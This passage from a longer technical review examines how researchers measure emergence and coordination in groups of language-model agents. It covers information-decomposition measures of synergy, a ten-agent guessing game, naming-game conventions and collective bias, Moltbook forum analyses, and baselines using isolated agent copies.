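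## Testing whether the group carries information its members lack

In Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment, identifying the better candidate required facts from all four agents. Similarly, observing a group's members together can let someone predict an outcome that nobody could predict by watching one member at a time. Information available only from several sources together is called synergy, and information that each of several sources carries is called redundancy. Some researchers now argue that "more than the sum of its parts" should mean synergy.

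### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Suppose a researcher watches two agents, X₁ and X₂, and asks how much they reveal about a target Y, such as whether their task succeeds. Mutual information gives the total but doesn't show how much comes from each agent. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the total into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique information from X₁ + unique information from X₂ + synergy

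This is partial information decomposition. What one agent reveals alone is its unique information plus the redundancy. Two examples with fair coins show the extremes:

| Agents and target | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent tosses its own coin; Y is whether the results differ (exclusive-or) | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit of synergy |
| Both agents report the same coin; Y is that coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit of redundancy |

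Subtracting the sum of what each agent reveals alone from what they reveal together gives +1 bit for the separate coins and −1 bit for the copies. This difference equals synergy minus redundancy, so the two can cancel out. Suppose each agent reports one shared coin and one private coin, and the target has two parts, the shared coin and whether the private coins differ. The agents reveal 2 bits about the target together and 1 bit each alone, so the difference is 0, although there is one bit of synergy and one of redundancy.

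Synergy doesn't require interaction. The two agents with separate coins could be in different buildings and unaware of each other. Their coins carry synergy only because the researcher chose a target that depends on both.

### Predicting what the group does next

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) uses the group's own future as the target. A feature V of the group's current state, such as the centre of a flock, is causally emergent if it predicts something about the group's future that no single member's state predicts.

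The first measure from Rosas and colleagues, emergence capacity, is the synergy that the members' current states carry about their joint next state. They proved that a group has some emergent feature exactly when this synergy is above zero, so a researcher doesn't have to guess what the feature is. Calculating the synergy requires a formula for redundancy.

The other measure, the practical criterion, avoids that by testing one chosen feature:

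Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σ I(Xₖ; V′)

V′ is the feature one step later, and the sum is over all members k. V is causally emergent if Ψ is positive, but a negative Ψ is inconclusive.

Suppose two agents each choose folder A or B every round. Each agent's choices look like coin tosses, but nine times out of ten the pair stays matched or stays different from one round to the next. If V is whether they match, its current value carries 0.53 bits of information about its next value. Neither agent's choice alone carries any information about V's next value, so Ψ = 0.53.

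Suppose both agents alternate A, B, A, B in step, and V is the folder they choose. V's current value perfectly predicts its next value, but so does each agent's current choice, so Ψ = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Ten such agents would score −9, because the criterion subtracts the same bit once for every member.

This can hide real synergy. Suppose the agents in the matching example also label their files, switching between red and blue in step, and V includes both the label and the match. V now carries 1.53 bits about its next value and each agent carries 1 bit about it, so Ψ = −0.47 even though the 0.53 bits of synergy are still present.

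Rosas and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated flock of ten birds. Ψ was positive only when the birds avoided each other moderately. With no avoidance, the flock was most orderly but failed the test, because the birds circled its centre so regularly that each one helped to predict where the centre would go.

A positive value can also mislead. Suppose two agents each toss a coin once, write down 0 or 1, and repeat that number every round. Over many runs, their total carries 1.5 bits about the next total, while each agent's number carries 0.5 bits about it. Ψ is therefore +0.5, although the agents never respond to each other. Few people would call this emergent behaviour, but the total meets the formal definition because neither agent's number alone is enough to predict the next total.

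V must also be computable from the members' current states. Otherwise the local temperature would count as an emergent feature of almost any group, because its current value predicts its later value and the agents' states don't.

### A guessing game for ten agents

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025; ICLR 2026) applied these measures to language-model agents. Ten agents play a game taken from research on human groups. Each agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't communicate and don't know the size of the group.

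If the target is 55 and ten agents each guess 5, the total is 50. If they all switch to 6, it is 60. Identical agents can go back and forth like this forever, so to reach 55, some have to guess higher than others.

Those differences could come from chance rather than roles. If each agent tossed a coin to choose between 5 and 6, the total would be 55 in about a quarter of rounds, and the group would have a 90% chance of success within eight rounds. (A target of 51 would be much harder, with about a 1% chance per round.) In preliminary experiments, raising the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%, as one would expect if random differences help. Each extra member reduced the odds by about 8%.

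The main experiment used GPT-4.1 at temperature 1, with 200 runs in each of three conditions:

- **Plain:** the agents got the rules and advice to search by halving the remaining range.
- **Persona:** each agent also got a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- **Persona plus others:** the agents got characters and an instruction to think about what the others might guess.

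The last prompt also told agents to consider whether others were guessing higher or lower, and to adjust their own guesses "to complement the group". Complementary guesses in that condition therefore partly reflect the instructions. The agents still had to work out, without talking, who would guess high and who would guess low.

Riedl measured how far each guess was from an equal share of the target, and used the group's total error as V. Riedl reduced each variable to two levels, high and low, then calculated emergence capacity for every pair of agents and took the median.

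To find out what the scores would be without coordination, Riedl shuffled the data in two ways. Here is how this works for two agents over four rounds:

| Round | Original guesses | Row shuffle | Column shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 8 | 3, 8 | 4, 6 |
| 2 | 4, 7 | 7, 4 | 5, 6 |
| 3 | 4, 6 | 6, 4 | 3, 8 |
| 4 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 | 4, 7 |

The row shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round. It keeps each round's total but destroys any stable role, such as the first agent always guessing lower. The column shuffle keeps the roles and moves blocks of two rounds, which breaks up the sequence of events.

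The column shuffle also disrupts patterns in each agent's own guesses. If an agent tends to repeat its last guess, its guesses are harder to predict after shuffling. Real data can therefore score higher than shuffled data even if no agent responds to the others. Riedl writes in the main text that this shuffle preserves individual dynamics, but according to the appendix it moves all the agents' guesses together in blocks, so it preserves those dynamics only within a block.

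As safeguards, Riedl removed each agent's linear trend and compared the groups with simulated agents that all follow the same halving strategy. But the simulated agents are identical, so they lack the random differences between real agents. Agents that search independently with a realistic amount of randomness would be a better comparison.

### What the 600 runs support

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so any change the prompts made to how the agents worked together had no clear effect on whether the group found the number.

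For the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of runs had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. But when Riedl combined all the p-values with Fisher's method, the result was below 10⁻¹⁶. The two figures are compatible. For example, if all 600 runs had a p-value of 0.25, none would be significant alone, but the combined p-value would also be below 10⁻¹⁶. A small effect in most runs could produce this pattern, and so could a small mismatch between the real and shuffled data, such as the one that habits create.

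The 3.5% doesn't show that synergy was absent, because redundancy lowers this criterion. By emergence capacity, about 32% of runs were significant. The breakdown by condition is more surprising:

| Test | Plain | Persona | Persona plus others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion, trend removed | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Runs with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
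| Emergence capacity with three levels, trend removed | p = 0.0004 | p = 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | p = 0.991 |
| Emergence capacity with three levels, compared with simulated agents | p = 0.999 | p = 0.896 | p = 0.025 |

In the main analysis, the evidence for synergy is weakest when agents think about each other, but on the project page (2026) Riedl describes both criteria as significantly elevated in that condition. The last row of the table, which Riedl considers the stricter test, does favour that condition. However, the row above shows the opposite result for the same runs, and p = 0.025 is weak evidence after so many tests.

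Riedl also looked at groups of three. I₃ is how much three agents' current guesses reveal about the group's next error, and G₃ is how much of this the best pair among them doesn't reveal:

G₃ = I₃ − information from the best pair

G₃ was significant in about 20% of runs. It isn't a pure measure of synergy, because a third agent can also add unique information. If the target were three separate coin flips and each agent saw one of them, G₃ would be 1 bit with no synergy.

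Groups told to think about others had the highest I₃, but their G₃ was lower than in the plain condition (p = 0.036) and no different from that in the persona condition. This suggests redundancy, meaning that their members mostly carried the same information about the group's next error. Riedl likewise describes these agents as having "highly overlapping task-relevant information".

A high I₃ doesn't show that a group is getting closer to its target, either. A group's next error is very predictable if it alternates between guessing too high and too low. Agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did this constantly. Their I₃ was significant in 15.8% of groups, compared with 2% for GPT-4.1, but they solved the task only about 10% of the time. Conversely, if five agents always guessed 5 and five always guessed 6, their roles would be perfectly complementary, but I₃ would be zero because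 nothing varies.

The evidence that agents differ from one another is stronger. A statistical model that doesn't use information theory showed lasting differences between members in many groups, particularly in the two conditions with personas. The particular personas in a group, and how much they differed, had no detectable effect on success or synergy.

It is less clear that these differences explain the synergy. G₃ was significant more often against the column shuffle, which moves the rounds, than against the row shuffle, which mixes up the agents. Riedl takes this as a sign that stable identities matter, but it seems to be evidence against this. If G₃ depended mainly on who made which guess, the row shuffle should have lowered it more.

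A run ends when the group succeeds, so groups that fail have more time to develop patterns, which could make synergy look harmful. Riedl therefore measured synergy over the first ten rounds and reweighted the data to account for the 23% of runs that ended sooner. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014).

Riedl then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much the instruction to think about others raised success by raising synergy. The estimate was 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from just below 0 to 7 and p = 0.053. Riedl describes this as marginal in the main text but significant in the appendix. The study randomly assigned the prompts but not the synergy, so something else that increases both early synergy and success could produce the same estimate. The result is therefore little more than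 a reason to run an experiment that changes synergy directly.

### Results with other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, with at least 100 runs per condition:

| Model | Success, plain | Success, persona | Success, persona plus others | Practical criterion, combined p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 |
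| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.662 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.0002 |

The combined test of emergence capacity was highly significant for all four models, including the small Llama model that nearly always failed, so a significant result does not show that a group works well. Every model had a higher success rate when its agents had personas, but telling agents to think about each other lowered success for three of the models and added at most two percentage points for the fourth.

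Qwen3 often got stuck reasoning about the feedback. It would work out that 8 was too low and 9 too high, without accounting for other agents also changing their guesses. Riedl fixed this by prompting it to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering. This instruction may also have raised its measured synergy, because repeated guesses make agents more predictable.

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* compares models with people in the same game. People's guesses became more stable over time, while models often failed to improve from one game to the next and changed their guesses too much. Telling players how far off the total was helped people substantially but made little difference to models. These simple measures show what went wrong more directly than a synergy score does.

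### The case for making synergy the test

Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the field needs this method because "synergy" and "emergence" mean too many things. Researchers use them for interactions inside a neural network, for teams that outperform single agents, and for people who do better with AI. Without a common criterion, nobody can compare these claims or properly dispute them. Riedl and Rosas propose calling behaviour emergent only if the parts of the system carry synergistic information about a task-relevant outcome.

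They think the decomposition clarifies what simpler measures capture, even when a full calculation is impossible, but they don't want it to replace those measures. They also distinguish between detecting synergy, locating it, identifying its cause, controlling it and predicting it. Their checklist for reporting results includes naming the parts, the target and the time lag, trying a second measure of redundancy, and testing the code on cases with known answers.

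The checklist would improve most papers on groups of agents, but the proposed criterion is harder to accept as a general definition. The performance score is usually the target in the synergy calculation, so changing the score changes the synergy. Riedl and Rosas say instead that the criterion doesn't depend on how performance is scored, unlike the sudden jumps in ability that can come from all-or-nothing metrics.

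Suppose two agents work separately, each with a 50% chance of finishing its part, and the project succeeds only if both finish. Together, their results provide 0.81 bits of information about whether the project succeeds, and each result alone provides 0.31 bits. The redundancy formula in the paper's main text gives a synergy of 0.5 bits. If the outcome being predicted is instead whether the first agent finished, the synergy is zero. So the all-or-nothing score created the synergy even though the agents never interacted.

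Their definition is also broad enough to include knowledge that someone already had. In their example of people working with AI, they count anything the AI prompts a person to remember as synergy, because it appears only when the two work together. By that standard, an agent that reminds a colleague to run the tests has created synergistic information. Such a reminder may be useful, but most people mean something else when they say that a society of agents has emerged.

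Riedl and Rosas cite the guessing game as their main evidence about groups of agents. They say that thinking about others moves groups towards "synergy dominance", which is hard to reconcile with the lower emergence capacity and G₃ in that condition. They also summarise the evidence as showing synergy in "agent pairs, not triplets", although Riedl's paper reported significant G₃ in all three conditions.

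Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, use another formal account of emergence. They look for cases where causes are stronger, meaning less uncertain, when a system is described at a larger scale. A group could satisfy one definition and not the other, so adopting information decomposition wouldn't settle what emergence is.

### No agreed measure of redundancy

Only three equations relate the four parts of the decomposition, so researchers need to define one part separately, usually redundancy. To measure it, Williams and Beer take each possible outcome, find the least information that any source gives about it, and average these minimums. A common alternative, minimum mutual information, takes the smaller of the two agents' individual totals.

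*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that the Williams–Beer formula doesn't fully capture what redundancy should mean. The two agents that each toss a coin and then keep repeating the result show the problem. Their joint next state is the two coins, so the natural answer is that each agent has 1 bit of unique information and there is no synergy. But both formulas count 1 bit as redundant, because each agent provides the same amount of information, even though it is about a different coin. Since the total is 2 bits, they count the remaining bit as synergy.

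This matters for the guessing game because emergence capacity uses this kind of target. Two agents that tend to repeat their guesses can get a positive score without responding to each other, and the column shuffle doesn't fully correct for this. Riedl mainly used the Williams–Beer formula and checked the results with minimum mutual information, but that measure has the same flaw, so the check is not very reassuring.

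Riedl also describes minimum mutual information as conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. Rearranging the equations gives

synergy = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + redundancy

so overestimating redundancy also overestimates synergy. In the example of the two-part project, minimum mutual information gives 0.5 bits of synergy. A different method, which Riedl and Rosas explain in their appendix, gives 0.31 bits for the same case.

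No formula has every property researchers want. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that, with three or more sources, three requirements can't all hold: the basic rules of Williams and Beer, the rule that no part is negative, and the rule that two independent coins share no information about the pair they form. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) maps which proposed properties are compatible. Riedl and Rosas accept that no measure is best for everything and recommend choosing one to suit the problem. A claim of synergy is therefore much stronger if it holds under measures that give different answers for the repeated coins.

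### Choosing the variables and getting enough data

The practical criterion requires a group variable, V, but no redundancy formula. In the matching example, Ψ is 0.53 if V is whether the agents match. If V is the first agent's choice, Ψ is zero, because that choice doesn't predict the agent's next one. Riedl tried both the group's error and a statistical summary of the guesses as V. A researcher who tries twenty variables and reports the best one will often find emergence by chance.

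The results also depend on what counts as a part. If we describe two coins as "the first coin" and "whether they differ", instead of as two separate coins, the synergy in the exclusive-or example disappears, because one part now contains the whole answer. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2022) defend this dependence in *Greater than the parts*, since a theory about parts and wholes has to depend on the parts. Individual agents are a natural choice of part for most claims about groups, but the researcher still has to decide whether to record their guesses, their messages or how much they change their minds.

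Short runs also make estimates of mutual information too high on average, because random patterns in a small sample look like real ones. Two independent fair coins have no mutual information, but after ten tosses of each, the standard estimate averages about 0.09 bits. Emergence capacity for two agents compares four possible current states with four possible next states. If the states are all random, ten observations give an average of about 0.7 bits of apparent information, and some of this will count as synergy.

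Riedl reduced this bias by using only two levels per variable, adding half an observation to every possible outcome, and subtracting the median score of the shuffled data. These corrections can be larger than the effects being measured. With two levels, V has at most 1 bit of entropy, so uncorrected Ψ can't exceed 1. Corrected values reached 4.88, so the correction added at least 3.88. The median Ψ after removing trends was only 0.07.

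Using two levels also discards detail. Guesses of 7 and 40 may both count as "high", although they would affect the total very differently. Adding levels keeps more detail but requires more data, and the results with three levels show how much the conclusions can change.

These measurements are harder to make in large groups. The full decomposition has 4 parts for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. Larger groups also need more data. Ten agents with two possible states each have 1,024 joint states, far more than a few dozen rounds could cover.

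Riedl therefore measured synergy in pairs and triplets and took the median. A group of ten has 45 pairs, so if three agents coordinate closely and the rest ignore each other, only three pairs are affected and the median may not change. Measuring pairs also misses synergy that requires three agents. If three agents each toss a coin and the target is whether the number of heads is odd, no pair of tosses reveals anything about the answer.

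O-information, another option, measures the balance between redundancy and synergy as a single number and is easier to compute for large groups. A value near zero can mean little of either or a lot of both, which is the same weakness subtraction has in the coin examples. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026) offers a version of Ψ that corrects for redundancy, which Riedl and Rosas suggest considering when the ordinary criterion is negative. This version would be worth trying on groups of agents that share a model, because they tend to make the same choices and the ordinary criterion subtracts that overlap again for every member.

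## Measuring conventions and change in large populations

Synergy quickly becomes impractical to calculate as a group grows, but researchers can count how many agents use each option in a group of any size. Such counts suit claims about conventions. A convention is one of several equally good ways of acting that a population has settled on, such as driving on the left. Since the options pay the same, payoffs can't explain which one wins. These are the main things to measure:

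| Measure | How to get it |
|---|---|
| Share using each option | Count recent choices |
| Time to consensus | Count rounds until nearly all recent pairs match |
| Collective bias | Take the share of separate populations that settle on an option, and subtract either the share expected by chance or the share of lone agents that choose it |
| Critical minority | Find the smallest fraction of agents that can make the rest switch by always using another option |
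| Basin of attraction | Find all the starting points from which a population ends up on a given option |

### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, had language models play a naming game:

1. The program picks two agents at random from the population.
2. Each agent sees the allowed names in random order, along with the choices and points from its last five games.
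3. Both agents choose a name at the same time.
4. If the names match, each agent gains 100 points. Otherwise each loses 50.
5. Both agents add the result to their memory, and the program picks the next pair.

The prompt describes a game with one partner and doesn't mention a population. The game rewards matching, so agents unsurprisingly learn to match. The interesting questions are whether the whole population ends up with the same name, and which name.

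With 24 agents and ten letters to choose from, populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents agreed on one letter within 15 rounds of 24 games each, while Llama 2 populations took longer. When Llama 3 agents could use the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, but A was also their overwhelming first choice, so little interaction is needed to explain that result.

The researchers then allowed only two letters, Q and M. They also tested how many agents that never changed their letter it took to overturn an established convention:

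| Model | First choices for M | Populations that settled on M | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

None of the first-choice shares differs significantly from 50%, yet the Llama populations nearly always chose the letter M. Flint Ashery and colleagues report a collective bias for Claude too, but its result of 26 out of 40 could be chance (p = 0.08). Overturning either letter in Claude's populations also took the same number of agents, which suggests little or no bias.

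The critical minorities range from 2% to 67%, compared with about 25% in a similar experiment with people. Llama 3.1 populations that started on Q switched to M without any push. For every model except Llama 3, the switch had to happen within 30 rounds, so smaller minorities might succeed given more time.

The bias comes from how agents react to their history. Llama 3.1 agents almost always repeated a name that had worked, and switched after a single failure. After two failures, they treated the letters differently. An agent that had failed to match its partner with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the most likely histories, M's share was 50.8% in the first game, 48.7% in the second and 56.3% in the third.

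The claim that the agents "exhibit no bias individually" therefore applies only to their first choice, which shows no detectable bias. A researcher could find the later bias by showing one agent invented histories, but would still need to run the population to find out which histories actually occur and what they lead to.

### How a slight preference grows

A simplified game shows how pairwise play can amplify a small preference. Suppose 52% of a very large population starts with name A and the rest with B. In each round, every agent meets a random partner. Pairs that match keep their name, and agents in the other pairs each copy a random agent from a successful pair. (This resembles the copying of higher earners in the social-dilemma simulations.) If A's share is p, its share in the next round is

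p′ = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

In the first round, 27.04% of pairs match on A and 23.04% match on B, so A's share rises to 27.04/50.08, or 54.0%. Over the next five rounds it rises to 57.9%, 65.5%, 78.3%, 92.8% and 99.4%. If A had started at 48%, B would have won by the same steps. The boundary between the two basins of attraction is therefore at 50%.

Chance matters more in small groups. If each agent independently starts with A 52% of the time, A has the early lead in about 58% of groups of 24, counting ties as half. This rises to 90% for groups of 1,000 and over 99.9% for groups of 10,000. Collective bias can therefore grow with group size even though the agents are the same.

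A different reaction to failure can reverse the initial preference. Suppose only 45% start with A, but agents that fail to match choose A 70% of the time in the next round. A's next share is

0.45² + 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 × 0.7 = 0.549

One round later it is 64.8%. Most agents preferred B at first, but the population is moving towards A. Under this rule, A wins from any starting share above zero, so a few agents trying A would overturn even a full consensus on B.

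### Group size and the mean-field prediction

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) tests how much group size matters for real models. It uses GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, with eleven pairs of socially meaningful words, such as "her" and "his".

An agent that remembers up to five games, each a choice between two words, has 1,365 possible memories. The researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing each word for every memory, then ran simulations from these records without calling the model again. In the paper's 2025 preprint, they compared the recorded probabilities with Phi-4's actual answers for 64 memories. Four of the 64 differed significantly at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce.

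In groups of 24, interaction had three kinds of effect:

- **Amplifying a preference:** Llama and GPT-4o agents slightly favoured "Mexican" over "American", and their groups favoured it more strongly.
- **Creating one:** agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their groups settled on "African" more often.
- **Reversing one:** agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but their groups more often settled on "gay".

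For Llama, the reversal appeared only in groups of six or more, so a test with four agents would have missed it. The direction of the bias also depends on the model. Phi-4 and QwQ-32B groups settled on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", even though the individual agents had nearly identical preferences. The standard naming game, in which agents have a fixed bias, predicts amplification but not the other two effects.

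Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. To explain this, Flint and colleagues used a mean-field model, which treats the population as infinitely large so that chance averages out:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents whose memory changes, and the sum counts those that end up with memory k.

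Above a certain group size, every simulation that reached consensus settled on the same word, as the mean-field equation predicts. That size ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ-32B choosing between "Black" and "White". There is therefore no general group size above which the equation's prediction is safe to use.

The equation also shows whether a consensus would survive a small disturbance. In the preprint, for GPT-4o and Phi-4, consensus on either word was stable in all eleven pairs. A large population could therefore keep a convention it would never have chosen from a fresh start. Large Llama populations never settled on one word for two of the pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more".

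These results concern copies of one model that meet at random. Groups that mix models or follow a realistic network could behave differently. Bias still appeared and grew with group size when agents also gave short reasons for their choices. The researchers call the effect collective misalignment, by which they mean a mismatch between a group's outcome and its members' preferences, not a conflict with human values.

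The basins look different when agents can see everyone's choice. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed each agent a list of the opinions that all the others supported and asked it to pick one of two. For nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, nearly all the answers fitted one formula:

P(first opinion) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

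The majority m runs from −1, when all agents support the second opinion, to 1, when all support the first. The model's own bias is h, and β is how strongly it follows the majority. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent picks the first opinion 60% of the time when the others are evenly split, but only 4% of the time when 95% of them support the second. So a group can get stuck on the opinion its members are biased against. With β = 2, this can happen whenever h is between about −0.27 and 0.27.

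More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in this range for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Some groups kept an opinion after the agents that had pushed them towards it were gone. But the prompt contained little except the list, and agents couldn't see their own previous opinion, so some of this conformity may be the model continuing a pattern in the text. Agents with more context might conform less.

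### Roles, phrases and problem-solving on Moltbook

Moltbook, the forum for AI agents described in the first section, does not control which agents interact. Yee and Koh analysed an archive of 90,704 agents and 2.73 million interactions from the forum's first three weeks in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026).

To look for specialised roles, Yee and Koh described each agent by five network features, such as how many replies it sent and received, and grouped similar agents. The best grouping had six clusters and a silhouette score of 0.91. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when agents are much closer to their own cluster than to any other. But 93.5% of agents were in a single low-activity cluster, and another cluster contained only one agent. The score is weak evidence of a division of labour because, as Yee and Koh acknowledge, it mainly shows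 that active agents differ from inactive ones.

A comparison with randomised networks is more useful. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions, and that the network had patterns that unequal activity alone doesn't explain. These patterns don't necessarily mean that the agents specialised.

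To study how information spreads, Yee and Koh looked for phrases of two to five words that more than one agent used. They treated the first post containing a phrase as its source and later posts as adoptions. This gave 10,323 cascades, whose sizes followed a heavy-tailed distribution, with a few far larger than the rest. It also gave 8.6 million adoptions, about three times the number of interactions in the archive, which suggests that the definition is too loose, since agents can easily write the same two words independently.

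The two statistical models of adoption are hard to reconcile. In one, the chance that an agent adopts a phrase rises from about 0.8% with no exposures to 9% after ten, then peaks at 22% after about 22 exposures. In the other, each extra exposure is associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption, which would cut the rate by over 99% after ten. Only the first shows a rise that levels off, though Yee and Koh interpret both as saturation. The second result may arise because exposures accumulate over time while interest in a phrase fades.

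The analysis of joint problem-solving covered 164 technical threads, each with at least three agents, five comments and half an hour of discussion. Each thread received a score from 0 to 1 based on its code, tests, valid syntax and comment quality. Only 11 threads reached 0.5, and on average the group threads scored well below single-agent threads of similar length (Cohen's d = −0.88, a large difference).

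This doesn't show that working together made the agents worse. Yee and Koh note that the group threads may have dealt with harder problems. A thread without code also scores at most 0.3, so a group that fixed a bug with one sentence of good advice would fail. Successful threads had more participants, 21 on average compared with 9, but a larger group is more likely to include someone who posts code. Comparing groups and single agents on the same task, as Silo-Bench does, avoids these problems.

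### How much humans steered

As the first section described, Li inferred from irregular posting times that people were prompting many of the accounts. A few operators can also dominate the totals. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in Li's data and posted nearly all of theirs on 5 February. When several of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Yee and Koh's archive covers that day, so some of its busiest "agents" may be one person's script. The platform claimed 1.5 million agents, but a security company traced them to about 17,000 human accounts.

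Regular posting times don't rule out human steering. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and some of these files leave the agent much more freedom than others. An agent can therefore post every four hours without prompting and still express the opinions its owner gave it.

Owners also keep changing these instructions. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, surveyed 53 owners, of whom 50 had changed their agent's setup and about two-thirds did so at least weekly. The survey covered owners of unusually distinctive agents, and only 19% of those contacted gave usable answers, so the figures may not apply to the whole platform. One owner told his agent to focus on food affordability, then broadened its subject to finance when its replies became repetitive, which in a log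 would look like the agent developing a new interest.

Lai and colleagues also analysed 13.5 million posts and comments to see whether agents became more alike. An agent's posts became less varied over its first four weeks. The evidence that agents grew more similar to each other is weaker. That trend was no longer clearly different from zero when the researchers removed the effect of platform-wide changes by comparing agents of different ages in the same week.

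### Why logs can't separate influence from similarity

Suppose half the agents on a forum have owners who like cryptocurrency, and agents talk only to others in their own half. In one week, 80% of the agents whose owners like cryptocurrency mention a new token, compared with 10% of the others. Among agents whose contact mentioned the token, 72% mention it too, compared with 23% of the rest. No agent influenced another in this example, but the difference makes it look as if mentions of the token spread from agent to agent.

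*Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of Moltbook's network, cites the standard result that similarity and influence are generally confounded in observational data on social networks. Researchers could separate the two on Moltbook if the archive recorded the interests of the agents' owners, but it doesn't. It also doesn't record which model each agent runs on, so researchers can't account for shared training either.

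The order of events doesn't show that one agent copied another either. Li found that "my human", one of the forum's best-known phrases, came from the platform's own instructions to agents. If one agent reads the instructions and uses the phrase on Monday, and another does the same on Tuesday, the second will seem to have copied the first.

*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) recommends agent-level fixed effects, which compare each agent with itself at other times. This controls for lasting differences between agents, such as a gloomy personality. It doesn't control for an owner rewriting an agent's instructions partway through the study, or for two agents reacting to the same news.

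An experiment on the feed would be much more convincing. Li found that 86% of first contacts between agents came from new posts in the feed, so the platform could choose at random which agents see a post and compare what the two groups write afterwards. If the agents that saw the post use its phrases more often, the post influenced them, whatever their owners had in common.

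## Ruling out shared training, extra computation and chance

Researchers usually can't choose what appears in an agent's feed on a platform like Moltbook. If they run the agents themselves, they can also run the same agents in isolation, so that no agent sees what another does. Any agreement that remains doesn't come from interaction.

Quite a lot of agreement can remain. In the Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents named a code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

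### Agreement between isolated copies

To measure this effect, a researcher starts many copies of the agent with the same model, prompt, tools and files, but without access to each other, and counts how many pairs make the same choice. Suppose Anthropic's other 12 agents all chose different names. Then 153 of the 435 possible pairs agreed, or 35%. Only agreement above the isolated rate counts as evidence of coordination:

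excess agreement = (agreement in the group − agreement between isolated copies) / (1 − agreement between isolated copies)

This is Cohen's kappa with the agreement rate of isolated copies in place of chance agreement. As a hypothetical example, if isolated copies agree 35% of the time and agents that share a forum agree 60% of the time, the excess is 0.25 out of a possible 0.65, or 38%. If isolated copies agree 58% of the time, the excess is 0.02 out of a possible 0.42, or 5%.

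A theoretical baseline can't replace the isolated copies. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) describes a game in which two copies of a model independently pick option A and earn 3 and 2. In the mixed equilibrium, each would average 1.2. A researcher who used the equilibrium as the null model would conclude that the agents had coordinated, even though they never interacted. The paper also rotates the labels of the options, because agents that habitually pick the first option would also agree.

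A group that divides labour should instead agree less than isolated copies do. In another Anthropic swarm, the agents could talk to each other and were each told to create something impressive, but over half built ray tracers or self-hosting compilers. Without knowing how often isolated copies build the same things, we can't tell whether talking reduced the duplication or had no effect.

The isolated condition should change nothing except the contact between agents. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a data store that the prompt described as each agent's own workspace, but that all four shared. Two of the agents held complementary halves of one problem. With GPT-6 Astra, both of these agents found the answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt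 the experiment from a written protocol. When each agent had a private store with the same prompt and commands, both figures fell to 0. Removing the store would have been a weaker control because it would also have changed the instructions.

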